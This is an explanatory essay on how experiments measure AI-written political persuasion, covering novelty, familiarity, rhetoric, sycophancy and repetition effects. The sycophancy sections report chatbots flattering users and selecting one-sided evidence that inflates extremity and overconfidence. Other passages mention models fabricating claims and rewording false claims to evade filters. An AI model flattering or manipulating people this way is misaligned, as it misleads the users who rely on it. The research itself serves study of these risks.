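# Separating novelty from familiarity in tests of AI-written political persuasion

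## What a persuasion experiment measures

In a persuasion experiment, researchers give a message to some people and withhold it from others, then compare what the two groups think or do. Psychologists and political scientists have tested speeches, leaflets and advertisements this way for decades. Since 2022, a growing number of these experiments have tested text from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues survey this work up to October 2025 in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*. They define persuasion as a deliberate attempt to move someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a particular direction.

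A typical result is that people who read a short AI-written message end up 6 percentage points (pp) more supportive of a policy than people who read nothing. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten US policy issues, then tested them on 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 pp.

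Suppose the policy is an increase in the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The message says that a full-time worker on $7.25 earns about $15,000 a year, and that anyone who works full time should be able to afford the rent. Some readers had never worked out the annual figure and learned it from the message. Others knew it but had not been thinking about it, and the message reminded them. Others already believed that full-time work should cover the rent, and were persuaded by seeing that value connected to the policy. Any one of these effects, or any mixture of them, could account for the whole 6 pp.

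### The treatment effect

People's opinions differ, and change over time, for reasons unrelated to a message. Random assignment accounts for this by having a computer decide by chance who reads the message. The people who read it and the people who don't are then similar on average in age, party and prior opinion, as well as in traits nobody measured. If their opinions afterwards differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

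Let Y(1) be the answer a participant would give after reading the message and Y(0) the answer they would give without it. Nobody can observe both, but an experiment can estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across all participants, called the average treatment effect, by subtracting the non-readers' mean answer from the readers'. If readers average 58 on a 0–100 scale and non-readers average 52, the estimate is 6 points.

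Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a scale of this kind with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with three statements about an issue, talked with a chatbot or read a message, and rated the same statements again. The treatment effect is still the difference between the groups' second ratings. The first rating mainly makes the estimate more precise.

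A raw before-and-after change is a weaker measure of persuasion than a comparison with a control group. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Americans who held an economic misconception discussed it with ChatGPT, and their agreement with it fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That is a large drop, but everyone in the experiment had the conversation. The researchers randomised a notice shown beforehand about the model's possible bias. People chosen because they gave an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway, and without a group that skipped the conversation, the researchers cannot subtract that shift from the drop.

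Even a clean treatment effect is an average, and very different patterns can hide inside it. Every reader might move 6 points. A fifth of them might move 30 while the rest stay put, or half might move 16 points towards the policy and the other half 4 points away. The same goes for the three stories about the minimum wage message. Say a fifth of readers learn something and move 15 points, two-fifths remember something and move 5, and two-fifths hear their values echoed and move 2.5. The contributions are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. Swap the contributions of learning and echoing and the experiment returns the same number. (Real readers are messier than this, since one person can learn, remember and nod along within a single paragraph.)

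A shift of 6 pp on an agreement scale does not mean that 6% of people changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 26 still opposes the policy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) counted changes of side separately in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They found that 48% of people who began opposed to a stance supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with various groups of human persuaders.

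A treatment effect also depends on what the message is compared with. In the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI messages moved opinion by about 6 percentage points compared with no message, but no model did significantly better than messages the researchers had written themselves. The 6-point effect therefore includes everything the message did to its readers, including whatever any competent message on the subject would have done. Some researchers instead use an active control, such as a chat with an AI about a non-political subject.

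### Beliefs and attitudes

*Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (Albarracín and Zhou, 2025) defines a belief as a judgment of probability and an attitude as an evaluation, and distinguishes both from behaviour, which is overt action. For example, "A full-time worker on $7.25 an hour earns about $15,000 a year" is true or false, and a person's belief is how probable they think it is. Being for or against "The minimum wage should be $15" is an attitude.

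Attitudes and beliefs are easy to confuse in questionnaires, which often present both in the same format. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used attitude statements about whether the minimum wage should rise to $15 and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The economic misconceptions in the ChatGPT study, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, were beliefs. A participant can give up that belief and still want lower taxes.

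People can change their factual beliefs without changing their opinion of a candidate. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues report two experiments from the 2016 US presidential campaign. In one, participants read a news article about Donald Trump's convention speech, which suggested that crime was rising steeply. Some versions of the article added official figures showing that the homicide rate in 2015 was half that of 1991. The other experiment tested a correction about jobs in Michigan and Ohio on the night of a televised debate. The corrections made people's factual beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on opinions of Trump.

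Facts can change attitudes, but only when the attitude depends on the belief being changed. Whether someone likes a candidate depends on much more than one crime statistic. *When Information Affects Attitudes* reports a direct test. The researchers used language models to draw out people's views on an issue they cared about and the belief they described as central to those views. Participants then read an AI-written factual argument against the central belief, an argument against a relevant belief they had not mentioned, or a placebo. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they targeted, and the effect was still present a week later. Attitudes changed more, and for longer, when the argument targeted the central belief.

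To say that readers learned something from the minimum wage message is therefore to claim both that the message changed a belief and that the changed belief then changed their attitude. An experiment that measures only agreement with the policy does not test either claim separately.

### Three things people call familiarity

Describing a message as "telling people what they already know" or "preaching to the converted" can mean at least three things: the audience has met the argument before, already accepts its conclusion, or already accepts the premises and values it starts from. These often occur together, so they are easy to treat as one, but each can occur alone.

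People can be familiar with an argument without accepting its premise or its conclusion. Suppose a restaurant owner opposes the $15 minimum wage. She has heard many times that better pay reduces staff turnover and so covers its own cost, but she has looked at her books and thinks this is false.

A hospital porter has supported the $15 minimum wage for years because his sister would get a raise. He now reads for the first time that people should vote for it because it would discourage employers from hiring unauthorised immigrants. He already accepts the conclusion, but the argument is new to him, and he strongly objects to its premise because he does not want to discourage anyone from hiring immigrants.

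A retired accountant opposes a $15 minimum wage. She wants the government to spend less on welfare and knows that many people in low-paid jobs receive food stamps. Someone with her views might want the minimum to rise, because taxpayers are topping up wages that employers could pay. She accepts every premise of this argument, but she has never thought of it or come across it, and she doesn't accept its conclusion.

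A message that "appeals to what people already accept" would be different for the porter and for the accountant, and so would its possible effects. The accountant could change sides, whereas the porter's attitude can hardly become more favorable, though the message might change how certain he is or whether he bothers to vote.

Most AI persuasion experiments measure only whether people already accept the conclusion, using a rating they give before the message. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points overall and by 15.2 points among people who had at first disagreed. This larger effect is weak evidence that AI does best with people to whom its arguments are new. Disagreeing with a policy is a poor guide to whether someone has heard the case for it, as the restaurant owner shows, and people who start near the bottom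 of a scale have more room to move up.

### Novelty is relative to a person

The philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between psychological and historical creativity applies well to persuasion experiments. Psychological creativity means having an idea that is new to you, while historical creativity means having one that nobody has had before. *Creativity in a Nutshell* gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to her, although Shakespeare had it first.

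Boden was writing about people who come up with ideas, but the same distinction applies to readers. An argument is novel to a person who is unlikely to have considered it before, however old it is. This is close to the idea behind Vinokur and Burnstein's experiments of the 1970s on group discussion. Researchers therefore can't establish novelty by inspecting the message alone or by searching a model's training data. For example, Joan Robinson explained in 1933 how an employer with little competition for workers can hold pay down, so that a minimum wage might raise pay without reducing employment. That argument appears many times in the training data of any large language model, but it may be new to a voter who never took an economics course.

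The accountant's case shows that the facts in a novel argument need not be new either. She knew about the food stamps and her own views on welfare but had not connected them. Boden counts such unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of the main forms of creativity.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, measured novelty against what individual people had seen. They sampled about 5,000 Twitter users who had passed on a rumour, and about 25,000 tweets that had reached those users in the 60 days before. They used a statistical model to describe each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics, then calculated how far each rumour was from the tweets the user had recently been exposed to. False rumours were further away than true ones on every measure they tried, and drew replies that expressed more surprise. The method misses whatever people heard off Twitter,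 and because it compares topics, it would count a fresh argument about an everyday subject as familiar.

The result is not surprising, because people may already have come across a true fact, while a fact that a model invents during a conversation is nearly always new to the reader unless it happens to match a rumour already in circulation. The invented fact may well feel like knowledge, too. In the 2026 dialogue experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' sense of having learned a lot. "Readers learned something" therefore has to mean that they came to believe something new, whether or not it was true.

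In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model under an ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence. This is a fairly weak test of whether fabrication persuades better, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Why the source of an effect matters for misuse

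A government regulator or an AI company that learns a model produces a 6-percentage-point effect may want to know how worried to be about a dishonest campaign. The answer depends on which explanation of the effect is correct.

If the effect depends on new content, a point should persuade less on a second reading, and less still once opponents and newspapers have spread it. A campaign would need a steady supply of new points about issues people know little about. Language models are good at supplying them, and invented points are the easiest to produce. The natural safeguards are therefore to train models to be accurate and to check their claims. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this responsibility falls mostly on the people who build and deploy the systems, because participants in their dialogue experiments could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Accuracy checks would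 do little against a campaign that selects true but one-sided facts.

Forecasting an effect that depends on volume requires a different calculation. Volume can mean many people seeing a message once, or the same people seeing it repeatedly, in which case the illusory truth effect (the tendency to rate a statement as truer after meeting it before) may increase the effect with each exposure. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens or hundreds of times more persuasive than average ones. A message that shifts opinion by 6 pp and reaches 10,000 people produces a total shift of 60,000 scale points, while one that shifts it by 2 pp and reaches a million people produces a total shift of 2 million. In such cases volume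 matters more to the forecast than the effect measured in the laboratory, and the useful safeguards are account verification, limits on bulk posting and the detection of coordinated networks. Filters for identical text will not be enough, because Noels and colleagues describe research on campaigns that evade them by having a language model repeatedly reword the same false claim.

An experiment that measures only attitudes is likely to miss persuasion that gets people to act on views they already hold. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In an exploratory analysis, the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and the effects on action among people who had. The participants were paid and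 signing a petition takes little effort, so the finding may not extend to voting or to more demanding actions. But a regulator who looked for misuse only in changed opinions would miss the supporters who were moved to act. Fact-checking would not help much either, since a message can mobilise supporters without making false claims. Rules on disclosing who is contacting whom, and on using personal data to find sympathisers, would address the problem more directly.

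## Persuading people with what they already accept

Since antiquity, writers on rhetoric have argued that speakers persuade mainly by using what their audience already believes. If that is right, part of an AI-written message's effect depends on what its readers already believe, and studying the text alone will not reveal it. Some messages may also make people hold their existing opinions more firmly without changing them.

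### Arguments that the audience completes

The idea goes back at least to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle called the typical argument of a public speech an enthymeme. It is a deduction about things that could turn out either way, such as whether a war is worth fighting, and it starts from premises the audience accepts, so the speaker can often leave one out. In Aristotle's example, a speaker who wants to show that the athlete Dorieus won a contest with a crown for a prize need only say that he won at the Olympic games. Everybody knows that Olympic victors receive a crown, so the hearers add that step themselves.

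The minimum wage message becomes an enthymeme if its author cuts it to one sentence: a full-time worker on $7.25 an hour earns about $15,000 a year, so the minimum wage should rise. The full argument needs at least four premises:

- A full-time worker on $7.25 an hour earns about $15,000 a year.
- Nobody can afford the rent on $15,000 a year.
- Anyone who works full time should be able to afford the rent.
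- A higher minimum wage would fix this without costing workers their jobs.

The text states only the annual figure. Many readers know from experience what rent costs, and those who think full-time work should cover it supply that value judgment without noticing. Leaving out the claim about jobs, which is the one economists dispute, helps the author because a fact-checker will find nothing to correct. It won't help persuade the restaurant owner, who has looked at her books and will immediately think of jobs.

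Lloyd Bitzer, an American scholar of rhetoric, argued in 1959 that this joint work by speaker and audience is essential to an enthymeme. *Enthymemes* (2006) connects his view with Aristotle's remark that audiences especially applaud arguments whose conclusions they can predict. On this account, people partly persuade themselves, and they may trust the conclusion more because they reached it on their own.

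An enthymeme can still give a reader new information, such as the $15,000 if he had never worked it out, but the figure persuades him only because he already thinks full-time work should pay the rent. Suppose the figure alone and a reminder of that belief alone would each move readers by 1 point, and the two together move them by 6. Then 4 of the 6 points come from the combination. No experiment can divide those 4 points between new information and prior acceptance, because neither produces them without the other.

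### Giving accepted ideas more weight

Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca revived Aristotle's approach in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). In their account, a speaker begins from facts, values and priorities that the audience accepts, then tries to carry that agreement over to the conclusion. They treated agreement as a matter of degree, so a speaker can also strengthen the agreement of an audience that already accepts the conclusion.

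One way to do this is to give an accepted point what they called presence, by putting it vividly in front of people. They illustrated this with a story from the Chinese philosopher Mencius. A king sees an ox on its way to sacrifice, pities it and orders his servants to use a sheep instead. He knew a sheep would suffer too, but he had seen only the ox. A message about the minimum wage could do something similar by following one cleaner through a week on $290. A supporter of the policy might learn nothing from it and still care more about the issue afterwards.

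Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca also defended ceremonial speeches, such as funeral orations and national holiday addresses, in which the speaker praises things that the listeners already value. They thought that such speeches strengthen shared values so that people will act on them when a decision comes up later.

Kenneth Burke, an American literary critic, was more interested in the speaker's likeness to the audience, which he called identification in *A Rhetoric of Motives* (1950). One of his examples is a politician who tells a crowd of farmers that he was a farm boy himself, a remark that contains no argument about farm policy. Burke also cautioned against concentrating on single speeches, because he thought much of what convinces people does so through trivial repetition and daily reinforcement more than through exceptional skill.

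Tony Schwartz, an advertising maker, worked on the "Daisy" advertisement for Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign. A small girl counts the petals of a flower, a man's voice counts down, and a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody in the film mentions Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, but many viewers already thought he might use nuclear weapons, and they made the connection themselves. In *The Responsive Chord* (1973), Schwartz argued that messages generally work this way, by resonating with what listeners have stored from experience and earlier messages.

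All these writers reasoned from examples, which cannot show what the audience would have thought without the speech. But their ideas imply predictions that an experiment could test.

| Idea | What researchers could vary | What should happen if the idea is right |
|---|---|---|
| Enthymeme | Whether the message states a premise or leaves it out | Leaving it out costs nothing among people who accept the premise, and weakens the message among people who do not |
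| Presence | Whether a known fact appears in passing or in vivid detail | Readers give the fact more weight in their decision, but are no surer that it is true |
| Ceremonial speech | Whether people hear praise of a value they share or something unrelated | They become more certain and readier to act, while their position hardly moves |
| Identification | Whether the same argument comes from someone like the reader or unlike them | The argument works better from someone like the reader |
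| Resonance | Whether the audience has the relevant memory | The message works only on people who have it |

Researchers can randomise the message, but not the values and memories people already have. Viewers who remembered Goldwater's remarks about nuclear weapons probably followed politics more closely than those who did not, which could explain a difference in their reactions. To avoid this problem, researchers could teach a random half of the participants the background fact, then show everyone the same message a few days later. Burke's point about repetition is harder to test with a single message, though psychologists have long studied repeated claims in the laboratory.

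### The Erie County panel

The best-known attempt to measure reinforcement in a real campaign is *The People's Choice* (1944), by Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet. A team of social scientists stayed in Erie County, Ohio, from May to November 1940, while Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term as president against Wendell Willkie. They interviewed the same panel of about 600 people once a month.

The researchers wanted to know how often a campaign changes people's minds, so they classified its effects on the members of their panel. They called it reinforcement when someone who had already chosen a party stayed with it, activation when an undecided person came to support the party that people of similar religion, income and place of residence usually supported, and conversion when someone switched to the other side. By their count, the campaign reinforced 53% of the panel, activated 14% and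 converted 8%. Another 9% left their party and either ended up undecided or returned to it, and the remaining 16% showed no effect.

The preface to the second edition follows 483 panel members from their October interview to the election. Of these, 65 people, or 13%, did something other than what they had told the interviewer. Only 11 of them switched parties, while 26 had named a party and then stayed at home. Another six had not planned to vote but voted Republican, and all six said that a party worker had called on them at the last moment. Two separate polls would have suggested almost no change, because 42% of those who named a party in October intended to vote Democratic and 41% of those who voted in November did so.

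These figures record what people did during the campaign, but they don't measure its effect. Everyone in the county lived through the campaign, so the researchers had no comparison group. A farmer who favoured Willkie in May and again in October counts as reinforced, although he might have stayed loyal without any campaign. Undecided people also tend to make up their minds as an election approaches, whatever they read. And because partisans mostly chose to read and listen to their own side, if exposure and loyalty were linked, either could have caused the other. Even the six late Republican voters are uncertain evidence, since party workers choose whom to visit.

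The archived data, *Erie County Study, 1940*, include three further groups of about 600 people whom the researchers reinterviewed only once. Comparing them with the panel can help show whether monthly questioning changed people's answers, but these groups lived through the same campaign. It is also unclear how far the findings apply elsewhere. In the foreword to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983), Maxwell McCombs points out that some of the findings belong to a time before television, when most voters identified strongly with a party.

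The 53% is the study's most striking number but the least informative about persuasion. Loyal voters report the same vote intention whether they are sure or have doubts, so this measure cannot show whether anyone's loyalty grew.

### Outcomes that can register reinforcement

A 0–100 agreement scale is finer than a vote, but it has a similar weakness. A supporter who starts at 92 can rise by at most 8 points. Movements in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose a chatbot argues for each participant's existing view, and one participant rises from 80 to 85 while another falls from 20 to 15. The average is 50 both before and after the conversation, so the average treatment effect on agreement is zero even though both people moved.

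Researchers can keep such movements from cancelling out by measuring extremity, the distance between a person's answer and the middle of the scale. For an answer x, this is |x − 50|, which rises from 30 to 35 for both people in the example. But extremity still has a ceiling, and it misses some changes of mind, such as a move from 45 to 55, where the person changes sides but extremity stays at 5.

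Certainty needs a separate question, such as how sure people are of their opinion. A person can agree completely with a policy while being only 60% sure of that view, so a message could still strengthen it. Messages can also make people more willing to act, and a real choice is better evidence of this than a stated intention. The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues are useful here because they measured signing, and in an exploratory analysis the effect appeared mainly among people who had supported the petition beforehand. To measure presence, researchers could ask people how much a consideration mattered to them, or have them list their reasons and see which come first.

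All of these outcomes need a control group, as agreement does, because people may become surer of an opinion simply from stating it twice in a questionnaire.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Language models often side with the person talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. A chatbot that agrees with its user is a good way to test reinforcement, because the user accepts its conclusion before the conversation begins.

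*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments on political issues, with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. The researchers told the chatbot to validate the participant's view in one group and to question it in another, and gave it no special instructions for a third group. The control group talked with it about owning dogs and cats.

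Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that a chatbot that agreed with people raised the extremity of their views by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot that questioned people's views lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the model did not significantly increase extremity when it had no special instructions. So a developer or campaign could build a chatbot that entrenches people's views, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary chatbots were already doing so.

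In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tried to find out which part of a chatbot's agreement makes attitudes more extreme. Some chatbots used facts to support or challenge the participant, and others did so without facts. When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up with more extreme attitudes if the chatbot agreed with them than if it disagreed. When the chatbots gave no facts, agreement made no detectable difference to attitude extremity. Validation did make people enjoy the conversation more.

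This fits poorly with the rhetorical tradition, which suggests that affirming people's values is enough to strengthen those values. It also makes reinforcement harder to separate from new information. A supporter of gun control who hears five statistics in its favour already accepts the conclusion, but she may never have heard some of the statistics. Unless researchers ask beforehand what she knows, they can't tell whether the chatbot informed her or reminded her of facts she had half forgotten.

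*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how selected evidence can make even a careful reasoner overconfident. For example, a user might try to guess the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. The user guesses "even numbers rising by two", but the real rule is "any rising numbers". A chatbot that picks examples to suit the guess offers 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules. If the user assumes that this is a random example of the real rule, it counts in favour of the guess, because the narrower rule allows fewer sequences and so makes each one more likely. If every example is twice as likely under the guess, three of them turn even odds into 8 to 1 in its favour.

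In the accompanying experiment, confidence rose by 5.4 points between the first and third rounds among 105 people who used a GPT chatbot with its default behaviour. Because this is a before-and-after change, practice at the task may account for some of it. The same reasoning applies to politics, where a chatbot can give a user true statistics that all support one side. The reasoning depends on the user believing that the selection is fair. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues did tend to see chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased, and they saw those that disagreed as highly biased.

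Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, provide the main evidence on the other side. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to send to a stranger, or how far to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided at once or first talked with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

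The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by Conlon and Schwardmann's measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from that leaning. The conversation lowered the final choices of people who had leaned towards a higher answer by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people who had leaned towards a lower one by 0.103, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about 0.22. The more sycophantic chatbot supported the participant's leaning with 77% of its considerations, and the gap was about the same as with no conversation. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

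The most likely explanation is the other 38% of the considerations. People who lean one way have often overlooked reasons to lean the other way, so a few opposing points can outweigh many supporting ones they had already thought of. Errors also fell by 0.12 standard deviations in the tasks with a correct answer, which suggests that people were learning something useful.

Participants also became more certain, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. This does not show that the conversation reinforced their first leaning, because they rated their certainty about the choice they had just made, and on average the conversation had moved them away from that leaning. When Conlon and Schwardmann looked at confidence in the original direction, they found that the conversation had not significantly widened the gap between high and low leaners. Anyone who uses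 certainty to measure reinforcement therefore has to ask how certain people are of the view they held at the start.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, an ordinary chatbot did not make people more extreme, and one-sided content mattered more than flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect better than its agreement or flattery did. The remaining difference probably has to do with the topics. Many Americans have held a view on gun control for years and have heard the arguments against that view, whereas participants in the decision tasks gave their leaning on a problem they had first seen minutes before.

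Telling a chatbot to be agreeable tends to change its tone as well as its arguments, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused an effect. The eight questions in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) measure uncritical agreement separately from obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. A researcher who wants to vary only agreement can use them to check whether obsequiousness and excitement stayed the same.

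An experiment on party loyalty bears on Burke's idea of identification. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans write down their position on an issue they cared about. A chatbot then played a member of their own party or the other one, and agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers varied party and agreement separately, which is very hard to do with human partners. They found no sign that agreement from an ally strengthened participants' positions more than the other conversations did. Compared with an agreeing ally, an agreeing opponent reduced the difference in participants' warmth towards the two parties by 5.29 points, but this effect had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

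The experiment could easily have missed reinforcement. Participants rated their agreement with a summary of their own position, which they had checked and could correct, so most presumably began near the top of the scale, with little room to rise. Everyone also had one of four kinds of political conversation, and all four might have strengthened people's views equally, which comparing them would not reveal.

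Evidence that agreement changes what people are willing to do comes from studies of personal conflicts. Across three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. In one experiment, described in the 2025 preprint, participants recalled a real dispute and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not. Those with the affirming chatbot were also more convinced that they were in the right. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the comparison does not show what people would have done without any AI, so some of the difference may come from the non-affirming chatbot making people more conciliatory.

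## How repetition makes claims more believable

Psychologists have tested a narrower version of Burke's idea about repetition, the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer simply because they have seen it before. A reader may find the $15,000 figure in the minimum wage message convincing because they learned something from it, or because they had already seen it elsewhere.

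### The standard experiment

Researchers pick statements that sound plausible but that few people know to be true or false. Participants first read some of these statements, usually while doing something unrelated, such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes, days or weeks later, they rate how true each statement is in a second list that mixes the old statements with new ones. The effect of repetition is the average rating of the repeated statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Careful researchers also rotate the lists, so that a statement one participant has seen before is new to another. Otherwise the repeated statements might be more plausible than the new ones to begin with.

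Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, were the first to report the effect. Students rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects was true or false. They did this three times, two weeks apart. Some statements came back each time and others did not. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, while ratings of the others stayed the same. True and false statements both gained. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, give an example of each: lithium is the lightest metal, and the capybara is the largest marsupial. (It is a rodent.)

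Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect in standard deviations:

g = (mean rating of repeated statements − mean rating of new statements) / standard deviation of the ratings

A meta-analysis found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, it estimated the effect of repetition at g = 0.37. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 64% of the ratings of repeated statements would be above the average for new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. An earlier meta-analysis, of studies up to 2006, estimated 0.53 for the same comparison.

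Nearly all of these studies showed each person a mixture of old and new statements, which makes the old ones stand out. A persuasion experiment normally shows the message to one group and not to another, so nobody sees that contrast. Only five of the 366 results Ye and colleagues collected came from studies that compared separate groups. Their average effect was 0.17, with a margin of error that included both no effect and a larger effect than usual.

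### Plausibility and politics

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, tested invented political headlines that had circulated on Facebook. People rated a headline as more accurate if they had seen it once before, both in the same session and a week later. This held even when the story was labeled as disputed by fact-checkers or clashed with the reader's politics.

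Ye and colleagues found a smaller effect for headlines (0.17) than for standard trivia statements (0.41). They suggest this is because researchers often did not choose the headlines for their ambiguity, and because the look of a social media post may put readers on guard. Lyons (2023) repeated real political headlines about two weeks apart in three representative US surveys. The effect grew with age and was strongest in people over 60, but the differences between age groups were small.

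Repetition can make a claim more believable even to people who reject its conclusion. People who endorse climate science, for example, find sceptical claims more believable after hearing them again, according to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*. Similarly, a restaurant owner who rejects the idea that better pay can cover its own cost might find it slightly more believable each time she hears it.

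Researchers disagree about whether repetition makes extremely implausible statements more believable. In an experiment with 409 people, Pennycook and colleagues found no effect for statements such as "The earth is a perfect square." Hassan and Barber cite later research that did find an effect for statements this implausible. The answer scale could explain the difference. Suppose repetition adds 6 points, out of 100, to how plausible any statement feels, and people answer "true" only above 50. Their answer would change if a statement rose from 47 to 53, but not if it rose from 2 to 8. The same 6-point effect would then look large for statements near the middle of the scale and disappear at both ends.

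The effect of repetition depends heavily on what people do when they first see a claim. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 when participants had first only read the statements, but 0.10 when they had first judged whether the statements were true. With headlines, the first task can matter even if it doesn't mention truth. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* compares two earlier experiments, and the effect was larger in the one where people first rated how funny the headlines were than in the one where they first rated how willing they were to share them. Deciding whether to share something probably makes people think about its accuracy.

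Researchers can measure prior beliefs by first asking participants whether the claims in a message are true, but asking also prompts the kind of checking that weakens the effect of repetition.

### Why people believe what they have heard before

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind handles information. When someone reads for the second time that a giraffe's pregnancy lasts 425 days, the sentence is easier to take in. They notice the ease but not its source, and treat it as a sign of truth. If this is right, other things that make a sentence easier to process should also make it more believable. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people gave higher truth ratings to statements in an easy-to-read font. Researchers have also reversed the effect of repetition by teaching people to associate ease with falsehood.

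A related explanation, the referential theory, holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, such as "giraffe" and "425 days", so the statement seems more coherent the next time. If so, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should increase belief as much as an exact copy. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 for paraphrases and 0.36 for exact copies, but the difference was not significant, and only 16 results involved paraphrases.

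On a rival account, believing repeated claims is often reasonable. If you ask ten strangers the way to the station, those who know will give the same directions, while those who are guessing will give different ones, so the answer you hear most often is probably right. Someone who has learned this from experience has some reason to trust familiar claims. Fluency could be how people keep track of what is familiar, in which case the two accounts describe the same mechanism and differ on whether using it is a mistake.

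Treating repetition as evidence of truth is a mistake in the laboratory, because the same researchers supply every repetition, so a second showing adds no evidence. Hassan and Barber point out that the effect can also survive when participants know that the source is unreliable, which is hard to explain if people are weighing testimony carefully. But people do not ignore such information altogether. Across the 16 results that Ye and colleagues found on cues to an unreliable source, participants on average rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

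Outside the laboratory, repetition is a useful guide to truth only if true claims get repeated more than false ones. Philosophy Talk's *Say it Enough, They'll Believe It* questions whether they do, given how much misinformation exists to sell products and candidates. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make a statement seem more fake as well as more true, which we wouldn't expect if people always took ease of processing as a sign of truth. What people conclude from familiarity may depend partly on what the researcher asks them.

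Repetition also affects people's memory of what they knew before. *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes research in which people falsely remembered having known a repeated claim beforehand. If researchers ask "Did you already know this?" after a message that makes its point several times, they may count a new argument as a familiar one.

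### Truth, liking and support for a policy

People also come to like things they encounter often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. This could explain higher truth ratings without any change in belief, because a participant who likes a familiar sentence might rate it higher on any scale she is given.

To tell the two apart, researchers can collect ratings of truth and of other qualities, such as interest or importance, for the same statements. They then compare the gains:

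truth-specific effect = (truth when repeated − truth when new) − (importance when repeated − importance when new)

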